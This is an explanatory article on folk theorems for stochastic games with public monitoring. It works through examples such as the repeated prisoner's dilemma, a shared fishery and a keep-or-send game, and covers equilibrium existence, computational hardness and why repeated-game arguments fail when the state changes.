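# Folk theorems for stochastic games with public information

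## What is a folk theorem, and what is a stochastic game?

In game theory, a folk theorem identifies the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium when they interact repeatedly. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players care enough about the future, they can sustain nearly any payoffs the game makes possible, from those of steady cooperation to those of mutual harm, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. The theorem is called "folk" because game theorists knew the first version and passed it on before anyone had published it.

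In each period of a stochastic game, the current state determines the payoffs from the players' actions, and those actions may affect the next state. The history in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) begins with Lloyd Shapley, who introduced these games in 1953 for two players with opposed interests. He proved that each game has a value, a payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can keep them from exceeding. Folk theorems came from the simpler setting in which players repeat the same game unchanged.

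### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. If the players meet once, each does better by defecting, and both end up with 0 although both could have had 1.

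Now let them play this game in every period, without end. The one-period game is the stage game. A discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's; "patient" players have a δ close to 1. A player who earns u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has the payoff

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the payoff from the whole stream on the same scale as a single period's payoff, so a player who earns 1 in every period has a payoff of 1.

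Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player who cooperates gets 1 in every period. A player who defects gets 2 today and 0 in every later period, a discounted average of 2(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting yields 0.8 at δ = 0.6, so cooperation holds, but 1.2 at δ = 0.4, so it fails. The threat is also credible, because defecting is each player's best reply once both expect defection. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies are best replies to each other after every possible history.

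No other scheme sustains cooperation below the threshold. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that for δ < 1/2 the only equilibrium of their prisoner's dilemma is defection in every period, and that many others appear at δ = 1/2. A short argument with the payoffs above shows why cooperation fails when δ < 1/2. Let K be the largest discounted number of cooperative moves a player makes in any equilibrium, where today's move counts 1, tomorrow's counts δ, the next δ², and so on. A player who cooperates today could instead defect from now on and never earn less than 0. So the cooperation this player receives from tomorrow on, which adds 2 to the payoff each time, must make up for the cooperation the player gives from today on, which subtracts 1 each time. The cooperation received adds at most 2δK, so K ≤ 2δK,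 which forces K = 0 when δ < 1/2.

### From one example to a theorem

The candidate payoffs in the general result are the feasible ones. A feasible payoff is a list of payoffs, one for each player, that some strategies produce, whether or not those strategies form an equilibrium. In a repeated game, the feasible payoffs are all the weighted averages of the entries in the payoff table. Players can reach these averages by alternating between entries, or by choosing what to play based on a coin toss that everyone sees. In the prisoner's dilemma, the feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2).

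The second ingredient is a floor. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible:

minmax payoff of player i = min over the others' actions of [max over i's actions of i's payoff].

The other players may randomise, which can lower the minmax payoff. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. As Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games*, an opponent who must openly pick a side lets that player win 1, while an opponent who flips the coin holds the player to an average of 0. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because in each period the player can best respond to the others' strategies. A payoff profile is individually rational if it gives every player more than their minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 0 for both players, and the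 part of the figure where neither gets less than 0 has corners (0, 0), (3/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3/2).

James Friedman showed in 1971 that patient players can sustain any feasible payoff that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the stage game does. The proof is the one just given, with a return to the stage-game equilibrium as the threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, this covers every feasible payoff that gives each player more than the floor, because mutual defection is the stage-game equilibrium and gives each player exactly the floor. In many other games the floor is lower than any stage-game equilibrium payoff, and holding a player down to it also hurts the players who carry out the punishment.

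In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, two players each choose C or D. If both choose C, each gets 1, and if both choose D, each gets −1. If their choices differ, the player who chose C gets 0 and the other gets −2. A player can therefore punish the opponent by playing D, which holds the opponent to 0 but gives the punisher −2 a period. The punisher will do this only if refusing would bring a longer punishment, and whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with an even longer one. This chain can continue forever without discounting, but not with it, because distant periods then count too little for a longer punishment to be much harsher.

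For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin get round the problem by having both play their punishing actions at once for a limited time, and restarting the punishment if either player deviates from it. Take the target payoff (1/2, 1/2), which the players reach if they use a public coin to play C, C with probability 3/4 and D, D with probability 1/4. After any deviation, both play D for one period and then return to the coin. A player who conforms in the punishment period gets −1 now and 1/2 afterwards, for a payoff of −(1 − δ) + δ/2. A player who switches to C gets 0 now and then faces the same punishment again. Conforming is at least as good exactly when its payoff is not negative, which means δ ≥ 2/3, and the same condition deters deviations when the coin selects D, D. The folk theorem is about which outcomes are possible, and these include poor ones, so patient players can be stuck at 1/2 in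 a game whose obvious solution gives both of them 1.

With three or more players, mutual punishment may be impossible and the folk theorem can fail. Suppose three players each choose between two options, and all get 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options from each other, so the floor is 0. Yet no equilibrium gives a player less than 1/4. However the players randomise, at least two of them choose the same option with probability at least 1/2, and the third can choose it too and get at least 1/4 today. If m is the lowest equilibrium payoff, then m ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δm, which gives m ≥ 1/4. The theorem fails here because all three players have the same payoff, so nobody can punish one of them without punishing all, or reward the punishers without rewarding the player they punished.

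Full dimension excludes such cases. The set of feasible payoffs has full dimension when it has an interior in the space with one axis for each player, so that one player's payoff can go up or down while the others' stay put. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, under this condition, for every feasible payoff that gives each player strictly more than the minmax payoff there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly that payoff. The strategies have three phases:

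- **Target play.** Everyone plays the actions that produce the target payoff. If player i deviates, the others turn to punishment.
- **Punishment.** For a fixed number of periods, T, the others hold i to the minmax payoff. Anyone who deviates here becomes the next player to suffer punishment.
- **Reward.** Afterwards play settles for ever on a payoff at which i gets somewhat less than the target, and every other player gets a small bonus ε above what that player would have received as the culprit.

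A patient punisher carries out the punishment because it lowers their own payoff for at most T periods, while the bonus lasts forever. T must be long enough to deter the culprit from deviating again in the reward phase, when they have no further long-run loss to fear. If the floor is 0, the best one-period payoff is 2 and the culprit's reward-phase payoff is 1/2, then deviating gains the culprit 1.5 and each period of punishment lowers their payoff by about 0.5. Four periods of punishment are enough if δ is at least 0.89.

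*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) shows that the proof needs only a condition weaker than full dimension, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) places a stricter requirement on the strategies, which must remain optimal at every high enough discount factor, even if the players' discount factors differ. With this requirement, full dimension cannot in general be dropped, even for two-player games.

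### When players see only a signal

So far we have assumed perfect monitoring, meaning that everyone sees every action, but players often cannot see each other's actions. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, the firms in a cartel choose how much to produce and see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member cheated by producing too much or that demand was weak. This is an example of public monitoring, in which players do not see each other's actions but all see the same signal, whose probability distribution depends on those actions. A player's realised payoff depends only on the player's own action and the signal, so it reveals nothing more about the others' actions.

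Punishment lowers payoffs even when nobody cheats if players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. Suppose the players of the prisoner's dilemma see only a signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one of them defects, and they cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect for ever. Their payoff v satisfies v = (1 − δ) + 0.9δv, so v = (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ), and cooperation now requires δ ≥ 10/13, about 0.77. At δ = 0.9 the payoff is 0.53 instead of 1, because a bad signal eventually triggers the punishment by chance. The payoff falls further as the players become more patient, to 0.09 at δ = 0.99. Green and Porter's firms return to collusion after a set number of periods, and the same approach helps here. At δ = 0.99, four periods of defection after each bad signal are enough to deter cheating and raise the payoff to 0.72. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin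 (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that better strategies can remove the remaining loss as δ approaches 1 when the signals distinguish well enough between one player's deviations and another's.

These schemes use public strategies, which depend only on what everyone has seen. In a repeated game, that is the record of past signals. A perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is a profile of public strategies that is a Nash equilibrium starting from every public history, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Players may deviate to strategies that use private information, such as memory of their own past actions, but they gain nothing by using it. If the others act only on the public record, a player can predict their play from that record alone and has a best reply that uses nothing else.

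The main reason for focusing on PPE is that play after any public history is again a PPE of the same game. The set of equilibrium payoffs is therefore the same in period 100 as in period 1, and one can split any equilibrium payoff into today's payoff and a continuation payoff from the same set. The continuation payoff is what a player expects from the next period on. Methods for computing the set depend on this property. Mailath and Morris (2006) call PPE the natural notion for public strategies and relatively easy to check.

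Wider classes of equilibrium lack the property, and Manea sketches why. Suppose players 1 and 2 both randomised last period and now want to base their play on the actions they drew. Player 1 can use their own action and the signal to guess what player 2 did, and so what player 2 will do next. Player 3, who did not see player 1's action, guesses differently. The players now have different beliefs about future play, and the rest of the game no longer has the same structure as the original game.

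Restricting attention to PPE can exclude some payoffs that rational players could sustain. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes use information better, and reach more efficient outcomes, with strategies that also depend on their own past actions. Where a folk theorem holds for PPE, the restriction hardly matters, because the PPE payoffs already fill the feasible and individually rational set in the limit.

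### Letting the game change

A stochastic game with public signals adds one thing to this picture: a state that everybody observes. The notation of Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, has these parts, all of them finite:

- S, the set of states, and Y, the set of public signals;
- A, the set of action profiles, where a profile a lists one action for each player;
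- r(s, a), the list of the players' payoffs when the state is s and they play a;
- p(t, y | s, a), the probability that the next state is t and the signal is y, given s and a.

In each period, the players observe the state s and simultaneously choose actions, which form the profile a. The signal y and the next state t are then drawn jointly with probability p(t, y | s, a), and everyone sees both. The public history at the start of period n is the list s₁, y₁, s₂, y₂, …, sₙ, and a public strategy assigns an action, or a random choice among actions, to each such list. Players discount and normalise their payoffs as before. A repeated game is the special case with a single state, and perfect monitoring is the special case in which the signal reveals the action profile without error.

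Kim and Obara (2023), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, split p into the chance of reaching state t from s under a and the chance of signal y given s, a and t, so players can learn about hidden actions from both the signal and the change of state. The new state also determines what the players can earn from then on, and therefore how much they can threaten or promise each other.

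A fishery shows both effects. Two fleets share a fishing ground whose stock is either plentiful or depleted, and neither sees the other's catch. The numbers are invented.

| Choices while the stock is plentiful | Payoffs this season | Chance of a depleted stock next season |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 0.1 |
| One overfishes | 2 for that fleet, −1 for the other | 0.5 |
| Both overfish | 0, 0 | 0.9 |

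While the stock is depleted, both fleets earn 0 whatever they do, and the stock recovers with probability 0.2 each season. When the stock is plentiful, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. If the stock never changed, the fleets would have no public information about each other, and they would overfish every season however patient they were.

With the changing stock they can do better, and with a very simple kind of strategy. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and ignores the rest of the record. Suppose that both fleets hold back whenever the stock is plentiful. Write H for a fleet's payoff when play starts with a plentiful stock and L for its payoff when play starts with a depleted one. Then

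H = (1 − δ) + δ(0.9H + 0.1L) and L = δ(0.2H + 0.8L),

which gives H = (1 − 0.8δ)/(1 − 0.7δ) and L = 0.2δ/(1 − 0.7δ). A fleet that overfishes once gains 1 today, worth 1 − δ, and raises the chance of depletion by 0.4, which costs it 0.4δ(H − L). Holding back is a best reply exactly when δ ≥ 10/11, about 0.91. Nobody punishes anybody in this equilibrium. The slow recovery of the fish does the work that the threat of permanent defection did in the repeated game. Overfishing in every season is a Markov equilibrium too, with payoff 0, at every discount factor.

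A model of changes in the party in power has a different structure. The state is the party now in government. Only that party has a decision to make, say whether to spread public money evenly or steer it to its own supporters, while the opposition can only wait. The government's actions affect its chance of winning the next election, and published economic figures are the signal. One of the examples in Hörner and colleagues has this structure, with two states and two players, each of whom moves in only one state. Economists have applied stochastic games in many other ways. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, mention persistent demand shocks, savings and capital stocks, and a model in which the state is each firm's know-how, which tends to grow when the firm makes a sale and to fade as the organisation forgets.

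The modeller has some freedom in defining the state. Since everyone sees both the state and the signal, the modeller could include the latest signal in the state and do without separate signals. Fudenberg and Yamamoto recommend keeping the set of states as small as possible, because their theorem requires that play can get from any state to any other, and unnecessary states can break that requirement.

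A profile of public strategies is still a PPE if it is a Nash equilibrium from every public history on, but the history now includes the current state. In a finite game, at least one PPE in Markov strategies always exists. The set of PPE payoffs, which in a repeated game is the same after every history, now depends on the current state, though on nothing else in the history. For example, fleets facing a depleted stock cannot expect the same payoffs as fleets facing a plentiful one. E_δ(s) denotes the set of PPE payoffs when the discount factor is δ and play starts in state s.

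In the fishery with δ = 0.95, the equilibrium in which both fleets hold back puts the payoff (0.72, 0.72) in the set for the plentiful state and (0.57, 0.57) in the set for the depleted state. At δ = 0.99, each fleet's payoffs in the two states are 0.68 and 0.64. As δ approaches 1, both approach 2/3, the share of seasons in which the stock is plentiful when both fleets hold back.

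## Does a perfect public equilibrium always exist?

In a repeated game, a perfect public equilibrium always exists, so the sets E_δ(s) are never empty. The stage game has a Nash equilibrium, perhaps in mixed strategies, and the players can repeat it in every period whatever signals they see. A player who deviates gains nothing today and doesn't affect later play. Hörner and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't carry over to stochastic games, because today's action may also change tomorrow's game.

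### Why state-by-state play fails

Fudenberg and Yamamoto show the difficulty with a single player and three states.

| State | Action | Payoff now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | either | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | either | 3 | 1 |

In state 1, a pays 1 and b pays 0, but the next period pays 0 after a and 3 after b. Either way, the player then returns to state 1. Over these two periods a yields 1 and b yields 3δ, so b is better when δ > 1/3, even though a is optimal in state 1 taken by itself. Always choosing a gives a payoff of 1/(1 + δ), and always choosing b gives 3δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9 these are 0.53 and 1.42. The loss from choosing a grows with δ because a more patient player gives more weight to the second period.

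One player can solve this by planning ahead. With several players, a state's value to each player depends on what the others will do there, and their choices depend on the states' values to them. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, describe a small game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each of two players controls one state and there is no equilibrium in pure Markov strategies. The following payoffs give such a game when δ = 3/4. "Keep" leaves the game in its current state and "send" moves it to the other one.

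| State | Who moves | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send, to collect 3 in every later period. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, because keeping is worth 1, while sending brings 0 and 3 in alternate periods, which is worth 9/7. If player 2 always sends, player 1 earns nothing by sending and should keep. And if player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep, because sending would leave player 2 with 0 in every later period. So there is no equilibrium in which each player either always keeps or always sends.

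The players can stop this cycle only by randomising. Suppose player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. State 1 is then worth 1 to player 1, who can get that by keeping forever, and state 2 is worth 4/3. Sending gives 0 now and 4/3 from the next period on, which is worth 1 at δ = 3/4, so player 1 is indifferent between keeping and sending. By the same calculation with the states exchanged, player 2 is also indifferent.

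### The existence proof

Every finite stochastic game has an equilibrium in Markov strategies, which many authors call stationary, at every discount factor below 1. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved this. Fink wrote the proof in terms of costs, and the argument below restates it in terms of payoffs.

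Fix Markov strategies for everyone except player i, and write x₋ᵢ(s) for what the others do in state s. Player i now faces a decision problem like the one with three states. Take any guess w(t) at what each state t is worth to player i, and improve it with the rule

(Tw)(s) = max over aᵢ of [(1 − δ) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, x₋ᵢ(s)) + δ Σₜ p(t | s, aᵢ, x₋ᵢ(s)) w(t)],

where p(t | …) is the total chance of reaching state t, whatever the signal. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the expressions in brackets differ by at most δd, and so do their maxima. Each application of the rule therefore shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a factor of δ or less, and repeated application leads from any starting point to the same limit w*, which the rule leaves unchanged. In the three-state example with δ = 0.9, start from a guess of 0 everywhere. The first round gives 0.1, 0 and 0.3 for the three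 states, and a still looks best in state 1. In the second round b is worth 0.27 there and a only 0.1. The values then climb to 1.42, 1.28 and 1.58.

Player i's best replies are the Markov strategies that, in each state, put probability only on actions that attain the maximum when w = w*. Any mixture of two such strategies is another one, so the set of best replies is convex. Fink's formulation gives this convexity because, with w* fixed, the expression in brackets is linear in the probabilities that player i uses in state s. A player's payoff from a whole Markov strategy is not linear in its probabilities, because the player's actions in one state affect how often the other states occur.

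The set of best replies must also have a closed graph, meaning that if strategies xₙ approach x, and best replies yₙ to them approach y, then y is a best reply to x. This holds because w* varies continuously with the others' strategies. A small change in x₋ᵢ changes the result of one application of the rule only slightly, and because the rule shrinks distances, these changes cannot build up into a large one over repeated applications. The inequalities that make each yₙ a best reply therefore still hold in the limit.

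In the game of keeping and sending, player 1's best reply is to send when player 2 sends with probability below 5/12, and to keep when that probability is above 5/12. At exactly 5/12, every mixture is a best reply. Player 2's best reply is to keep when player 1 sends with probability below 2/3 and to send when it is above 2/3, and player 2 is indifferent at 2/3. If we plot these best replies in a square, with one player's probability of sending on each axis, the two graphs cross once, at the equilibrium. Without the mixed replies at the thresholds, each graph would have a gap and the two would not cross.

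Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees in general that an equilibrium in Markov strategies exists. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set. If the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. The profiles of Markov strategies form a compact convex set, because each profile is a finite list of probabilities. The rule here assigns to each profile x the profiles in which every player uses a best reply to x, so a profile that belongs to its own subset is one in which each player uses a best reply to the others.

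So far player i has chosen only among Markov strategies, while a PPE must withstand every deviation, including those that use the signals or the player's own past actions. Nothing further is needed. By the definition of w*, no action in any state yields more than w*(s) when the next state t is worth w*(t). Apply this n times to an arbitrary deviation that starts in state s, and

payoff from the first n periods + δⁿ × expected w* of the state reached after them ≤ w*(s).

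As n grows, δⁿ goes to 0 and the left side converges to the whole payoff from the deviation. Takahashi does this calculation for Markov deviations. The same calculation works for non-Markov deviations, because the other players condition only on the state, so player i learns nothing about their future behaviour from past signals. The bound holds from every state, and therefore after every public history, so the profile is a PPE.

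The argument also works for more general games. Fink lets players have different discount factors and allows countably infinitely many states if payoffs are bounded. Takahashi allows infinitely many actions if the action sets are compact and payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous. His players do not discount, but the game ends after each period with at least some fixed positive probability, which serves the same purpose. *Noncooperative Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1971) simplifies the proof by replacing Kakutani's theorem with Brouwer's, which concerns ordinary continuous functions.

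Discounting, or a substitute for it, is essential because the shrinking of distances and the vanishing of δⁿ both depend on it. In *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019), each of two players wants only that play never leaves a certain set of states, so the distant future counts as much as the present. The game is finite and one player moves at a time, yet it has no equilibrium in Markov strategies, though it does have one in which the players remember who has already failed. According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, it was still an open problem in November 2026 whether games with long-run payoffs and three or more players always have an equilibrium that holds for all sufficiently patient players.

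### What existence does not give

The theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one for the players. When δ ≥ 10/11, the fishery has at least two equilibria in Markov strategies, one in which both fleets hold back and one in which both overfish, and the fixed-point argument does not select between them.

A repeated game has only one state, so its Markov equilibria are exactly the repetitions of a stage-game equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only Markov equilibrium is to defect forever, however patient the players are. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) makes the same point with tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat requires memory of past actions, which Markov strategies lack, and the best outcomes often depend on such tactics.

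Even when strategies can use memory, every PPE can be inefficient, however patient the players are. In the example from Hörner and colleagues where each of two players moves in only one state, the mover chooses L, which gives both players 1, or R, which gives the mover 0 and the other player 3. The only public signal is the state itself. Suppose the chance of staying in the current state is the same after L as after R. Then the other player cannot detect which action the mover took, so the choice has no later consequences and the mover takes L. A PPE exists, but its only possible payoff is (1, 1) at every discount factor, while each player would earn about 3/2 in the long run if both always chose R and the state kept changing.

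### Infinitely many states

In many economic models the state is a quantity, such as a capital stock, that can take any value in an interval. A Markov strategy is then a function on that interval, and the set of such functions is compact only under a loose notion of closeness, in which two strategies are close if they agree on average over every stretch of states. Under that notion the closed graph can fail. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If both play heads and tails on the same alternating stripes of the interval, their choices always match, however thin the stripes. But as the stripes get thinner, each strategy approaches, on average, a fair coin toss in every state. Two independent coin tosses match only half the time, so the payoff drops from 1 to 1/2 in the limit.

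Strategies with memory avoid the problem because players' actions in a state can depend on how they reached it, so they do not need a single rule that suits every visit. Mertens and Parthasarathy (1987, 1991) proved that subgame-perfect equilibria exist with very general sets of states, under a continuity condition on the transitions. In 2009, Hörner and colleagues still described these as the most general existence results, and they also cited Solan (1998).

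Markov equilibria can fail to exist. Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, gave two examples with finitely many players and actions and a continuum of states. In one, transitions are deterministic and players have perfect information, yet there are not even approximate equilibria in Markov strategies. The other was meant to cover games with absolutely continuous transitions, in which the distribution of the next state always has a density with respect to one fixed distribution. One might hope that this condition guarantees existence, because no action can then give positive probability to a set of states that has probability zero under the fixed distribution, so what players do on such a set doesn't matter.

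McLennan found a mistake in one of the two examples. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium”*, explain the error and present a new game, also by Levy, that has absolutely continuous transitions and no Markov equilibrium, so the original conclusion still holds. According to *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022), the new game has eight players, finitely many actions and the interval from 0 to 1 as its states. The fixed distribution spreads half its weight evenly over the interval and puts the other half on the point 1.

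*Corrigendum Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria* (2023) traces the trouble in these constructions to "circular" Nash payoffs, meaning that for given continuation payoffs, the equilibrium payoffs of the one-period game can form a loop. Fixed-point theorems need sets without such holes. For example, assign to each point of a disc all the points of the disc that are at least half a radius away from it. The graph is closed and no subset is empty, but the subset is a ring for points near the centre, and there is no fixed point because no point belongs to its own subset.

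### How hard a Markov equilibrium is to find

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not show how to find it. The class PPAD contains search problems whose solutions exist by a fixed-point argument of this kind. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player, one-period game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as any other problem in the class. A repeated game is a stochastic game with one state, so finding Markov equilibria is at least as hard.

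Changes of state alone can make a Markov equilibrium hard to compute. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard with two players and δ = 1/2, even if only one player moves in each state, so that every one-period game is trivial. The problem remains PPAD-hard for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than some small fixed amount by deviating. Hansen and Nie showed that this holds for any amount below about 0.0006 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. They also proved that the exact problem for two players is no harder than PPAD, and that if all the numbers that define the game are fractions, some equilibrium consists entirely of fractions, like the 2/3 and 5/12 above. This can fail with three players, for whom they built games whose only Markov equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

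The difficulty comes from requiring the same behaviour at every visit to a state. In the game of keeping and sending, an approximate equilibrium is easy to find if strategies may also depend on the date. Periods after 25 have a total weight of only 0.0008, so we can ignore them and work backwards from period 25, letting the mover take the better action at each step. No deviation from the resulting plan can gain more than about 0.002. But going back from period 25, the choices in the two states keep cycling through keep and keep, send and keep, send and send, and keep and send, just as the best replies did.

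*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast for a more permissive kind of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a device draws all players' actions jointly, and each player decides whether to follow it before learning what it drew. In one-period games, such equilibria are easy to compute by linear programming. In a stochastic game, finding one whose draws depend only on the current state is PPAD-complete, even with two players, two actions each, and transitions that only one player can influence. Efficient methods exist if the draws may also depend on the date. When one player controls the transitions, they also exist if the device draws a Markov strategy for each player once, at the start.

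## Why does the classic argument break when the game changes over time?

Every finite stochastic game has a Markov equilibrium, but a folk theorem covers many more payoffs, and to reach them the players must reward and punish each other for past play. The proofs for repeated games show how to do this, but they rely on three facts that hold when the game is the same in every period and can fail when the state changes. First, the other players can hold a deviator to the same minmax payoff on any date. Second, the gain from a single deviation becomes negligible as δ approaches 1. Third, players can rescale incentives that work at one discount factor so that they work at any higher one.

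### A floor that moves with the state

In a repeated game, the minmax payoff comes from a single payoff table. In a stochastic game, Hörner and colleagues define it over the entire game starting from state s, so it depends on s and on δ. The set of feasible payoffs also depends on both.

The game of keeping and sending, in which player 1 controls state 1 and player 2 controls state 2, shows how a change of state can remove a threat. In state 1, player 1 can hold player 2 to 0 by keeping forever. In state 2, player 2 can keep forever and earn 1. Player 2's floor is therefore 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, at every discount factor. Suppose player 1 sends because player 2 has promised to send play back later. Once play reaches state 2, player 1 can no longer threaten player 2 with 0, because player 2 decides whether play ever returns to state 1.

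Player 1's floor also differs between the states, but only by 1 − δ, which goes to 0 as the players become patient. The floor is 1 in state 1, where player 1 can keep forever. In state 2 it is δ, because the worst player 2 can do is send play back at once, and player 1 then gets 0 for one period and 1 in every later period. The difference in player 2's floor remains even when the players are very patient, because player 1 cannot force a return to state 1.

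The reward that follows a punishment raises a similar problem. In the fishery with δ = 0.95, the two fleets can earn at most 1.43 in total if play starts with a plentiful stock, but only 1.13 if it starts with a depleted one. A target of 0.7 each is therefore feasible only from a plentiful stock. If one fleet has depleted the stock by overfishing, the other cannot begin to punish it until the fish recover, which takes five seasons on average, because both fleets earn 0 until then whatever they do.

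In a stochastic game, a culprit's actions during the T periods of punishment can also affect the state in which the reward phase starts, so the culprit may accept lower payoffs during the punishment to finish in a better state. In a repeated game, a culprit who complies with the punishment cannot change the game that follows it. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, writes that stochastic games offer "a much richer set of deviation possibilities" than repeated ones.

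### Gains that do not shrink

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 once, which raises the player's average discounted payoff by 1 − δ. At δ = 0.99 that is 0.01, so a small permanent loss is enough to deter defection.

The argument breaks if the players choose only once, in the first period, and then receive the same payoffs in every later period. This is a stochastic game with a starting state and four absorbing states, one for each cell of the payoff table. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of 1 in every period, and the other player never has a chance to respond. The gain from defecting is (1 − δ) + δ = 1 at every discount factor δ. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium however patient the players are, even though the payoff (1, 1) is feasible and above the floor.

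Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be treated as the first period of a stochastic game with two states, the second of which is absorbing. If payoffs in the second state are always 0, each player's payoff is the one-shot payoff multiplied by 1 − δ, so the equilibria are those of the one-shot game for every δ. So no theorem can show that patience makes cooperation possible in every stochastic game, since it would have to hold for every one-shot game as well.

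Absorbing states also let players reason backwards from the end, which is impossible in an infinitely repeated game. A prisoner's dilemma played exactly ten times is a stochastic game with eleven states, the last of which is absorbing. Nothing follows the tenth period, so both players defect in it whatever happened before. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first.

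This unravelling happens because the players have nothing left to threaten each other with at the end. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, restore cooperation with a small amount of money. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with −3. Before the first of T periods, each player pays a deposit into a joint bank account, which grows with interest to 8 by the end. The deposits are tiny if T is large. After the last period, both players announce how to split the 8, and they get the money only if their announcements match. The splits (4, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 8) are all equilibria of this final step. A player who defects can therefore lose 4 in the split, which is more than the 3 gained by defecting in the last period. When δ is close to 1 and T is large,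 the players can then sustain any feasible payoff above the floor.

### Incentives that fail at a higher discount factor

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 1/2, the threat of permanent defection, which lowers the continuation payoff from 1 to 0, is just enough to sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.9, a much milder threat is enough. If a defection lowers the continuation payoff only to 8/9, a player who defects gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, the same as from cooperating.

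The same rescaling works in any repeated game. Suppose continuation payoffs w support a target payoff v at δ. At a higher discount factor δ′, the continuation payoffs

w′ = v + k(w − v), with k = δ(1 − δ′) / (δ′(1 − δ)),

support v with the same actions. Since k is less than 1, each w′ lies between v and the corresponding w. So if a set of payoffs is convex and the players can support every payoff in it with continuation payoffs from the same set, they can still do so at every higher discount factor. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this to prove their folk theorem for public signals. They could check a payoff set piece by piece, with a different discount factor for each piece, and then take the largest.

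The rescaling fails in a stochastic game so simple that nobody in it has a choice to make. In an example from Fudenberg and Yamamoto, one player with a single action moves back and forth between two states, and earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Starting from the first state, the payoffs are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with the value

(1 − δ)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + δ).

The player's value is 2/3 at δ = 1/2, with a continuation payoff of 2/3 each time the first state returns. Rescaling would therefore keep the continuation payoff at 2/3 for every higher δ. But the value is only 0.53 at δ = 0.9, and it approaches 1/2 as δ approaches 1. To give the player 2/3 at δ = 0.9, the continuation payoff would have to be 0.70 at the first return, 0.74 at the second and more than 1 at the sixth, which is impossible because the player never earns more than 1 in any period.

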